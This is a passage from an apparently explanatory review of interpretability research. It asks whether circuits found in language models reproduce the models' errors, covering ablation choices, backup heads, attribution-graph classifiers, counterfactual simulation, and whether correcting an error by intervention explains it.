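To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with right answers whose gap between the two highest logits was within 0.1 of the error's. On these pairs, the published circuit agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors. The circuit found by EAP-IG agreed with 81.9% of the right answers and 42.4% of the errors. Small logit gaps therefore explain some of the EAP-IG circuit's lower agreement on errors, but little of the published circuit's.

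Results on some other tasks support the objection more. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. After matching, agreement on right answers fell to 46.7%, so the circuit agreed with the model slightly more often on errors. With Gemma 2 2B on easier questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes.

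The matched results for names also suggest that some of the circuit's agreement with the model on right answers is luck. Suppose the circuit always favours the right name by 3, and the rest of the model adds −2.9 on one prompt and −3.1 on another. The full model gets the first right by 0.1 and the second wrong by 0.1. The circuit therefore agrees with the model on the first prompt and disagrees on the second, but both times it omits an influence about as strong as its own. Explaining why the model barely succeeded on the first prompt would require including that influence too.

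### Other tasks and attempted repairs

Some circuits reproduce errors fairly well. In one task, a four-layer network predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 names. The network gets 35% of the prompts wrong. A published circuit of eight heads reproduced 77.1% of the network's right answers and 35.8% of its errors, while an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 65.6% and 69.4%. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors at least as well as right answers, but it missed about a third of each.

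A small gap between correct agreement and error agreement can also be a bad sign, because it can result from low correct agreement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside the eight-head circuit with activations from a single other prompt instead of averages, the gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points. This was mainly because correct agreement fell to 47.2%, while error agreement barely rose, to 38.9%.

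The rarity of errors in the prompts used to find circuits doesn't seem to fully explain why circuits miss them. On the difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of those prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its errors.

For the naming task, repeating the ACDC search with errors making up half of the total weight raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. In 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching with 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

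They also replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from prompts the model got wrong. This raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the subject's logit raised it at least as much. The constant contains no information about why the model fails on one prompt rather than another, so the gain from the replacement values isn't good evidence that they had recovered a mechanism.

### Putting back what the circuit left out

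The most informative repair started from the published circuit and added heads. A head does its work separately at each position in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested them by actually restoring their outputs, and kept the set with the highest value of

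error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − λ × (number of additions).

The loss counts only if it exceeds half a percentage point, and λ is a small penalty for each addition. A circuit that lost 1.5 points of correct agreement would have to gain more than 8 points of error agreement to make up for it.

The search settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 prompts that had played no part in it, including 225 errors, the results were:

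| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With a constant bias towards the subject | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| With comparable random additions | not reported | 17.3% to 41.3% |
| With the 63 chosen additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

The random additions had a median of 29.3%, so restoring more of the network helps somewhat whichever heads are chosen. The circuit with the bias had nearly the same correct agreement as the extended circuit but reproduced far fewer errors. Together, these controls are strong evidence that the 63 additions contain specific information about when the model fails.

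The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original but lost 106 right answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would see almost no reason to prefer the extended circuit.

The circuit with the added heads is still far from an exact account of the model's errors. At 98.93% correct agreement, it gives the wrong name on about 276 prompts that the model gets right, compared with the 169 errors they share. As an error predictor, it would therefore have a precision of about 38%, compared with about 16% for the published circuit. On 5,200 new prompts, adding the heads lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the search had allowed. At that rate, the circuit would lose more matches with the model's right answers than it would gain with its errors.

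### How a bone changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues then studied the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out what the additions do. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier one, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The additions affect both the queries and the keys.

For example, given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the full model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information about the object (the bone). This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, which changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy that name. The published circuit already included all of these S-inhibition heads and name movers, but it left out the information about the object that led to the error.

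To test this, the researchers took only the change in what the S-inhibition heads read from the repeated name and fed it into the name movers' queries in the published circuit. The circuit then gave the same wrong answer as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also tested the object's effect by replacing what the added heads in the extended circuit read from it with what those heads would have read from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the experiment with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held at their earlier values, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore seems to pass through the S-inhibition heads, with some reaching the answer in other ways, but nobody knows yet which property of a bone produces it.

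In the other omitted computation, five heads in the first layer change how the network represents the recipient, whose name is the right answer. This changes the key that the name movers later use, so a name mover attends less to the recipient and a negative name mover attends more. Both changes favour the wrong person. Copying only the changed keys at the recipient's name into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none.

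Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors can result from either change alone. The two computations therefore both influence the same choice, and the errors can't be sorted into two separate kinds. The counts also leave out the 56 errors in the test that even the extended circuit didn't reproduce.

Two other studies had already suggested that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the published circuit's output with the full model's on a million combinations of prompts and replacement prompts, and looked at the worst cases instead of the average. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

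In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 7.5% of prompts with one of seven other objects. They count any first word other than the recipient's name as an error. This standard is stricter than the other test's, which is why the model gets only 79.7% right in their test and 99.1% in the other.

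Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for features that predict failure. The best one seems to represent cryptographic keys, and its strength alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.84. But when they removed it on the 45 prompts about keys, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four other random samples of prompts, some other feature was the best predictor, though "the keys" kept causing failures. The feature predicts errors well because it detects the word "keys". They note that several features together, or an earlier layer, might still be responsible for the errors.

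The published circuit omits the object partly because of how researchers test the circuit. When they replace a head's output with an average over prompts about many different objects, they remove its information about which object the current prompt mentions. Any error that depends on that information will disappear unless the heads that carry it are part of the circuit.

### Why matching the errors isn't enough

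If a circuit gives the right answer where the network fails, it is missing something that determined the network's choice, so it can't explain that error. In this sense, Zhang and colleagues are right to call reproducing errors a necessary test. The circuit may still be a good account of how the network usually succeeds, which is mainly what Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

A circuit can also reproduce a network's errors without explaining them. The full network reproduces all of its own errors, so high error agreement means little unless the circuit is much smaller than the network. Changes unrelated to the network's internal computation can raise error agreement too. Adding a fitted constant to each answer's logit only corrects a circuit's output, but for a circuit from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it raised error agreement on science questions from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3%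 to 70.3%.

Even for small circuits, a good match to a network's behaviour doesn't identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could replicate the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Two such circuits, like networks A and B earlier, could make the same errors but respond differently to an ablation.

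The case study is convincing because it tests its account with interventions as well as measuring agreement. Zhang and colleagues changed the object information, the queries and the keys separately, and the answers changed largely as their account implies. The 75.1% shows that the missing information is somewhere in the 63 additions, and the interventions show how some of it leads to the wrong name.

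### Heads that take over

Interventions can mislead when a network contains backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers, they expected the network to fail at the task, but the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. The researchers suggest that these backups come from training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

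Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three heads lowered the difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. To find backups, they measured how much removing each head changed the output, first with the name movers in place and then without them. A head whose effect grows is probably a backup. Ranking heads by this growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model.

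A circuit that omits the backup heads does not accurately reproduce what happens in the full model when parts fail. Gong and colleagues measured this by removing the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, then comparing how far the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.24.

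Some of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backups. The network rescales its running sum before computing the logits, and removing a head can change the scale so that the remaining contributions count for more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows this with a head in the last layer of a small model, where only the rescaling could have compensated. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, their method found the known backups even more reliably, so rescaling doesn't explain those backups.

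Compensation can hide the real cause of an error, because switching that cause off may leave the error in place, as in network B earlier. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers deal with such cases by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

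The same method works on networks. Under ordinary scoring, GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads appear more important than its main ones (0.74 against 0.14). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also held samples of later heads at their normal values, so that those heads couldn't compensate, the main name movers scored higher than the backups (1.16 against 0.60).

### The score depends on how researchers remove the rest

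Every measurement of a circuit depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Some methods set them to zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a normal value for a component. Replacing activations with their average over reference prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common and removes what varies between them. Resampling copies the activation from one other prompt, which may bring in misleading details. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

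Error agreement is as sensitive to this choice as other scores are. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for the published naming circuit:

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With resampling, the circuit appears much better at reproducing the model's errors, but it also gives the wrong name on about 8,700 of the 99,116 prompts that the model gets right. Only about 359 of the circuit's errors, or 4%, are shared with the model. With averages, about a fifth are shared. With the optimal constants, the circuit makes almost no mistakes on the prompts that the model gets right, but it reproduces even fewer of the model's errors.

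Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found large differences of this kind in faithfulness. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness score was well above 100%.

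The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model separates the names by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit separates them by 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, so the circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

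Makou and colleagues, whose 75 circuits for a copying task were mentioned earlier, report an even larger effect. In their bigger models, accuracy was 35% to 90% after zeroing whole components outside the circuit, but at most 0.5% after zeroing every connection outside it. Accuracy was lower in the second case because components in the circuit could no longer use connections that the search hadn't selected.

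Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly defines the task. Zeroing also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Substituting averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a circuit's score on one is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

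It is also unclear whether researchers should choose the replacement that gives the best score. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. The paper therefore uses averages, though it concedes that its circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

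The way researchers combine scores across circuit sizes can also change which method ranks higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two ways of ranking heads for a grammar task. The first recovers the behaviour with very small circuits. The second recovers nothing until the circuit is larger, and then overshoots the full model. A common summary that weights all sizes equally scores the second method higher, 1.01 to 0.94. Their own summary, which gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting, scores the first higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

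They also recommend measuring how much removing the circuit impairs the behaviour and other tasks. A circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't need it to, and removing a circuit can stop a behaviour just by damaging heads that many tasks need.

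## Two methods that join error prediction to mechanism

Two methods connect mechanisms with errors from the start, whereas circuit researchers usually work out how a network does a task and only later ask whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the network. Zhao and colleagues first predict which steps in a model's reasoning are wrong, then look for the parts of the model responsible. Huang and colleagues first find the internal variables that a model uses when it answers correctly, then predict an error when those variables no longer seem to determine the answer.

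### Turning a reasoning step into a graph

Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, starts by training a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The transcoder is a substitute for the layer's MLP that uses more readable features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, but only the 128 strongest can be active at any token, so researchers can list everything the transcoder adds to the residual stream at that token.

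The second stage is to build an attribution graph for each reasoning step, which maps the influences inside the model on that particular input. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the active features, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The connection from a feature s to a later feature or logit t has the weight

a_s × w,

where a_s is the strength of feature s on this input and w is how much each unit of it adds to t. If a feature for multiplication has a strength of 6, and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit of "Multiply", the connection has a weight of 3. Zhao and colleagues then prune the graph, keeping only the parts that account for a set share of the influence on the logits, such as 80%.

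Two graphs rarely have the same nodes, so the third stage reduces each graph to a fixed list of statistics. These include the number of active features, their average and highest strengths, the probability of the most likely next token, and the graph's density (the share of possible connections present). In the fourth stage, a classifier made of many small decision trees learns to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

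Zhao and colleagues collected examples by having the original Llama, without transcoders, solve arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions such as "not (False or True)", and school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger Llama model labelled each step right or wrong. A program also checked the arithmetic and Boolean steps, and the researchers kept only those where its result matched the larger model's label. The word-problem labels come from the larger model alone, so they are less certain. On a sample of arithmetic and Boolean steps, that model's labels matched human labels 84.1% of the time, but agreement was only fair after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.26).

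### What the classifier detects

The classifier predicted errors better than every other method Zhao and colleagues tried. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best other method | Better of two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.544 |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.560 |

The best other method was always a score computed from the model's logits, which needs no training on past errors. The only trained competitors were probes, and they did little better than guessing. This is surprising because Orgad and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95 on mathematics. However, the two studies used different tasks and different probes. Orgad and colleagues used the activations at the answer itself, while Zhao and colleagues averaged them over the whole step. Zhao and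 colleagues also tried the last token, which did slightly worse. For Boolean logic and word problems, their probes did best on the layer that holds the tokens before the model has computed anything.

So the table is good evidence that the graphs contain information about errors, but weaker evidence that they contain more of this information than ordinary activations do. The graph statistics also cover every layer, whereas each probe used only one. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on similar summaries of the activations across all layers, without transcoders.

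The statistics that describe the graph's structure matter least, although Zhao and colleagues call all the statistics "structural fingerprints" of a computation. Leaving out those on the connections, such as density and path lengths, lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out those on how strong and influential the nodes are lowered it to 0.883.

The results also depend on when they draw the graph. By default, they draw it at the last token of a step, so it traces how the model chooses what to write next. By then, any mistake in the step is already in the text, and the classifier may partly be detecting how the model reacts to it. When they drew the graph just before the step, the AUROC on arithmetic fell to 0.860. The area under the curve of precision against errors caught fell further, from 0.29 to 0.12. On word problems, the timing made almost no difference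 to the AUROC.

The classifier transfers poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| Word problems | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

When trained on arithmetic, it scores 0.570 on word problems, below the 0.626 obtained from the logits without training. Two of the scores are worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning produce different patterns of computation.

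They may be right, but the result could also appear if errors had the same effect in every task. Suppose a mistake always raises the number of active features by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100 in arithmetic and from 1,500 to 1,650 in word problems. A decision tree trained on arithmetic might put its cut-off at 1,050, and it would then classify every word problem as an error. Comparing each graph with what is normal for its task would help distinguish between these explanations.

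### Silencing one feature

The classifier predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.925 but doesn't explain them, so Zhao and colleagues examined the graphs by hand. Their main example is (7\*((5+9)+7)), where the model multiplied 14 by 7 when it should first have added 7 to 14. The classifier flagged this step, and an unusually strong feature in a late layer stood out among the statistics that mattered most. In the graph, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer, number 91814, that is strongly associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the failure and set that feature to zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and went on to reach the correct answer, 147.

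People had to supply the part of the explanation about multiplication, because the classifier receives only counts, averages and other summaries that don't depend on what the features represent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future classifiers could use the meanings of individual features.

The result is informative because the researchers had a specific hypothesis, that the error came from a feature promoting multiplication too early, and silencing that feature produced the right step. But the feature is in the last layer, followed only by the conversion to logits, so silencing it can change the next token only by changing the logits directly. In this case it presumably lowered the logit for "Multiply", and anything else that lowered that logit enough might have had the same effect. The experiment therefore identifies a feature that directly promoted "Multiply"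 but not what activated it, so it doesn't settle whether the model had represented the brackets well enough.

The second example needed the opposite intervention. On (-(5+(4\*9))), the model correctly got 41 inside the brackets, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The classifier's statistics suggested that a strong multiplication signal was missing. When Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and gave the correct answer, −41.

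They describe only these two corrections and don't give a success rate. They call the study exploratory, which is fair, because two successes out of more than 1,800 wrong arithmetic steps don't show how often a strong feature in the graph is responsible for the error. Meta has released the transcoders, so other researchers could try the same procedure on a few hundred of those steps.

It is also unclear which model's errors the graphs explain, because the original Llama wrote the labelled solutions but only the version with transcoders contains feature 91814. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual way to make the two versions match. For each input, researchers subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output and add the difference to the transcoder's output. The modified model then behaves exactly like the original on that input.

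The match no longer holds once someone silences a feature, because the added difference stays fixed, while the missing part of a real MLP might have changed too. For a last-layer feature, a simple check would be to subtract the feature's contribution from the original Llama's residual stream and see whether that model also outputs "Add".

### The same method on computer code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to programs written by Gemma 2 2B, treating each line as a step. Its classifier had AUROCs of 0.799 on Python, 0.722 on C++ and 0.681 on Java, while the best alternatives got between 0.51 and 0.59. None of the alternatives was a trained probe, so the advantage could come from training on past errors rather than from the graphs. The labels were GPT-4o's judgements of each line, not the results of running the programs.

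He and colleagues conclude that errors have universal signs that carry over between programming languages, but their results hardly support this. A classifier trained on C++ scored 0.532 on Python, compared with 0.799 for one trained on Python. Every transferred classifier beat the model's top probability, but that baseline is close to chance in all three languages.

They also corrected bugs by hand. In one case, Gemma had to write a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of it. When the middle item was too large, the program set the upper limit to that item's position ("high = mid") instead of the position before it ("high = mid - 1"). If someone searches the one-item list [5] for 3, the wrong version checks the 5 forever. They traced the error to a feature that they interpret as a habit of greedy matching, and silencing it made Gemma write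 the correct line. They report other successful corrections from amplifying features that were too weakly active, but describe these in less detail.

Another limitation of the graphs in these studies is that the calculation treats attention as fixed, as He and colleagues mention when they define the graphs. A graph can therefore include information that an attention head carried from a bracket to a later word, but it can't explain why the head attended to that bracket and not another. That reason may be the most important thing to know about errors in the order of operations.

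*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the graphs for a related problem, detecting where a model's written reasoning doesn't match what the model computed. It builds them for selected sentences in that reasoning.

### Swapping a variable between two prompts

Huang and colleagues begin with a task whose solution researchers already know. In PriceTag, a model has to determine whether an item's price falls within a range, for example whether $5 is between $3 and $8. The answer is "yes" only if two intermediate variables are both true: the price is above the lower limit, and it is below the upper one.

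To find where Llama 3 8B stores such a variable, they use interchange interventions. These are a form of activation patching that copies only part of an activation. The researchers run the model on two prompts, a base and a source. If h_base and h_source are the activations at the same place in the two runs, they replace the first with

h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base).

The rows of Q are a few directions in the activations, and QᵀQ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. If an activation had two numbers and the first stored the variable, a base of (1, 5) and a source of (0, 9) would give (0, 5), with the variable's value taken from the source and everything else from the base.

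Suppose the base asks whether $10 is between $3 and $8. The price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is "no". In the source, the price is below the upper limit. If the chosen directions store whether the price is below the upper limit, copying their values from the source into the base should change the answer to "yes". Distributed Alignment Search trains Q so that as many swaps as possible have the effect that the known solution implies. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have this effect.

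The swaps also suggest that when the price fails the first check, Llama answers "no" without using the second.

### Predicting errors from the variable

Once researchers have located a variable, they can test whether it determines the model's answer to a new prompt. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They copy the variable from the new prompt into k other prompts that the model answered correctly, and calculate

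score = (number of prompts that give the expected answer) / k.

In the task of naming the recipient, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Given a new prompt about Mary and John, the model answers "Mary", the first name. Researchers copy the variable into ten other prompts and expect the model to answer each with that prompt's first name. If it does so for nine, the score is 0.9, and "Mary" probably came from the usual mechanism. If it does so for only five, the variable holds no clear value, and "Mary" must have come from somewhere else. Huang and colleagues expect such answers to be wrong more often.

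The method can miss errors in the variable itself, because the score measures whether the answer came from the variable, not whether the variable is right. Suppose the variable clearly encodes "second" when the right answer is the first name, and the model answers "John", the second name. The model would then answer all ten prompts with their second name, as expected from its original answer, and the score would be a perfect 1.0. Researchers could expose this error by working out the variable's correct value from the prompt, which Huang and colleagues also allow, but anyone who can do that already knows the right answer.

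The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once the variable has been located. A probe learns to recognise the variable's value using only prompts that the model got right, and its confidence is the score. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the answer is probably right, whereas 0.55 means the value is unclear and the answer is suspect. Unlike an ordinary error probe, neither method has to learn from wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

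### Ten changes to familiar tasks

Huang and colleagues fitted every predictor on the ordinary versions of five tasks and then made ten changes that shouldn't affect how to solve them. Some of these, such as a different currency sign, are trivial to people. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the tests, using the best of four versions of the confidence score each time:

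| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient, names written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, text in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, misleading examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
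| Harry Potter refusals, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter refusals, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

(In the last task, the model has instructions to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and identifying a passage from them counts as an error.)

On price ranges with dollar signs, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. With a different currency sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. A comparison on familiar prompts alone would have favored the probe, even though it predicted errors less well when the currency sign changed.

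The location of the probe doesn't explain most of this difference. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary error probe on the activations that store the price variables, its score also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693. Value probing used the same variables and scored 0.777. Performance seems to depend on what the predictor learns from the variables as well as which activations it uses. An error probe learns what wrong answers looked like in the old data, which may change with the currency, while the other methods depend on how the model gets answers right.

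The test with misleading examples is the most convincing because it was made harder in stages. Each prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in another country. The model got 89% right with examples from Vietnam, but only 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931. The model may have been repeating "Suriname" with some confidence, even though the variable for the city's country held a different value.

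### When researchers know only part of the solution

In the price-range and recipient tests, the researchers know the whole solution, so a short program can predict the model's errors perfectly by comparing the numbers or finding the name that isn't repeated. The tests therefore aren't realistic uses of an error predictor, but they are valuable evidence that features with a known role in right answers remain reliable when the prompt changes.

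MMLU, the broad exam mentioned earlier, is closer to real use. Its questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and no single solution covers them. They share only the multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues located the variable for the position of the option the model selects. On ordinary questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. It did better when the questions included the distracting option, but only by 0.04.

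This makes sense because the variable covers only the end of the process. If the model misremembers a point of law and therefore clearly selects option B, the variable and the answer will both be B, so comparing them won't reveal the error. To predict that error, researchers would need to know how the model recalls the law, and Huang and colleagues agree that their account of MMLU is very incomplete.

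*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes progress on one part of this problem. Distributed Alignment Search normally needs carefully paired prompts and the right answer for each pair, and it learns from cases that the model gets right. The paper's method finds variables without curated pairs by training towards the model's own outputs instead of the answer key. Dropping the requirement that the model be right reduced the method's performance by only 0.9 percentage points on a small Gemma model, and training on the model's own outputs located variables better when the model was wrong. This is useful for explaining errors because a variable located only in successful runs may not play the same role in failed ones.

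### A harder test on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both of Huang and colleagues' methods on programs. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each was correct. The researchers ran the programs to find out which verdicts were right. They then trained predictors of wrong verdicts on one programming language and tested them on another:

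| Model and predictor | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen, value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 |

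For Qwen, the results resemble those of Huang and colleagues. Value probing beat the best method that ignores causal roles by an average of 0.042, a statistically significant difference. Value probes on random directions in the same layer scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage came from the particular directions, not from using few of them. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

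When Campos and colleagues moved from short programming puzzles to practical tasks, Qwen's trained predictors all scored below 0.5, while its plain confidence scored 0.552. A new kind of task evidently affects prediction more than a new language does. No method reliably predicted wrong verdicts on both collections of problems.

The gpt-oss results also illustrate the blind spot described above. In some layers, swapping the located variable changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time, but value probes in those layers scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than probes on random directions. The variable controlled whether the model answered "Yes" or "No" but contained almost no information about which answer was correct. Huang and colleagues had found that variables that control the output better generally also predict errors better, except when the swaps worked almost every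 time.

Even Qwen's advantage came mainly from identifying the problems on which its verdicts are unreliable. When the researchers compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, all of Qwen's trained predictors scored about 0.62. They also tested probes that predict whether the program itself is correct. On familiar languages, a probe on Qwen's activations before it had written any code scored 0.891, and a probe on its activations after it had read the finished program scored 0.886. These probes detect in large part how hard the problem is for the model, just as Han and Zhang's mentors seem to detect hard images. A predictor can also rely on difficulty even when researchers know where the model stores a variable.

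### What each method adds to an explanation

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification starts with real errors, so it can lead researchers to parts of the model that matter only when it fails. But the classifier just chooses which steps to examine. A simpler predictor could do that, and the attribution graph would be equally useful for tracing the error afterwards. The explanation depends on the graph and the intervention. So far, researchers have worked through two cases for Llama and one for Gemma.

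Counterfactual simulation connects prediction to mechanism more closely. Its score comes from intervening on a variable with a known role, so a low score means that the variable that usually determines the answer isn't determining this one. A low confidence score doesn't show this. However, a low counterfactual simulation score doesn't reveal what did produce the answer. In the Suriname example, it wouldn't show whether the model copied the country from the examples or guessed. The method also doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

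Interchange interventions could help show why the model multiplied too early. If researchers used expressions that the model solves correctly to find the variable that stores the next operation, "add" or "multiply", they could copy its value from the failed run on (7\*((5+9)+7)) into other expressions. If the model then began the next step in those expressions with "Add", the variable held the right operation in the failed run, and something later, such as feature 91814, overrode it. If the model began with "Multiply", the variable already held the wrong operation. Counterfactual simulation would flag the error in the first case and miss it in the second.

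## Whether correcting an error shows that it was explained

Silencing one feature made Llama add instead of multiply, and amplifying a few reliable heads fixed missing brackets. It is tempting to conclude from corrections like these that researchers have found the cause of the error. The reasoning goes:

1. A network gives a wrong answer.
2. Researchers change one part of it and leave everything else alone.
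3. The network now gives the right answer.
4. So that part caused the error.

The first three steps show that the change was enough to correct the answer, but not that anything was wrong with the part beforehand. In the same way, aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Adding enough to the right answer's logit will correct any wrong answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) did nearly this in *Legible Failures* to check that their software worked. They pushed the final activations of eight language models towards the right answer, which corrected 99% to 100% of the errors. The push would have worked whether the errors came from weak support, competition or a missing fact, so its success is not evidence for any of these causes.

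### Corrections that work almost anywhere

Subtler corrections can have the same problem. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a method for making a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picks the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then takes the difference between each chosen head's average activations on true and false answers and adds it to that head's output. This worked much better at the chosen heads than at 16 random ones, which seems like good evidence that the chosen heads matter for truthfulness.

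Wang and Veitch then replaced this fixed push with one trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the chosen heads, the trained push worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. But it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective on their own, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

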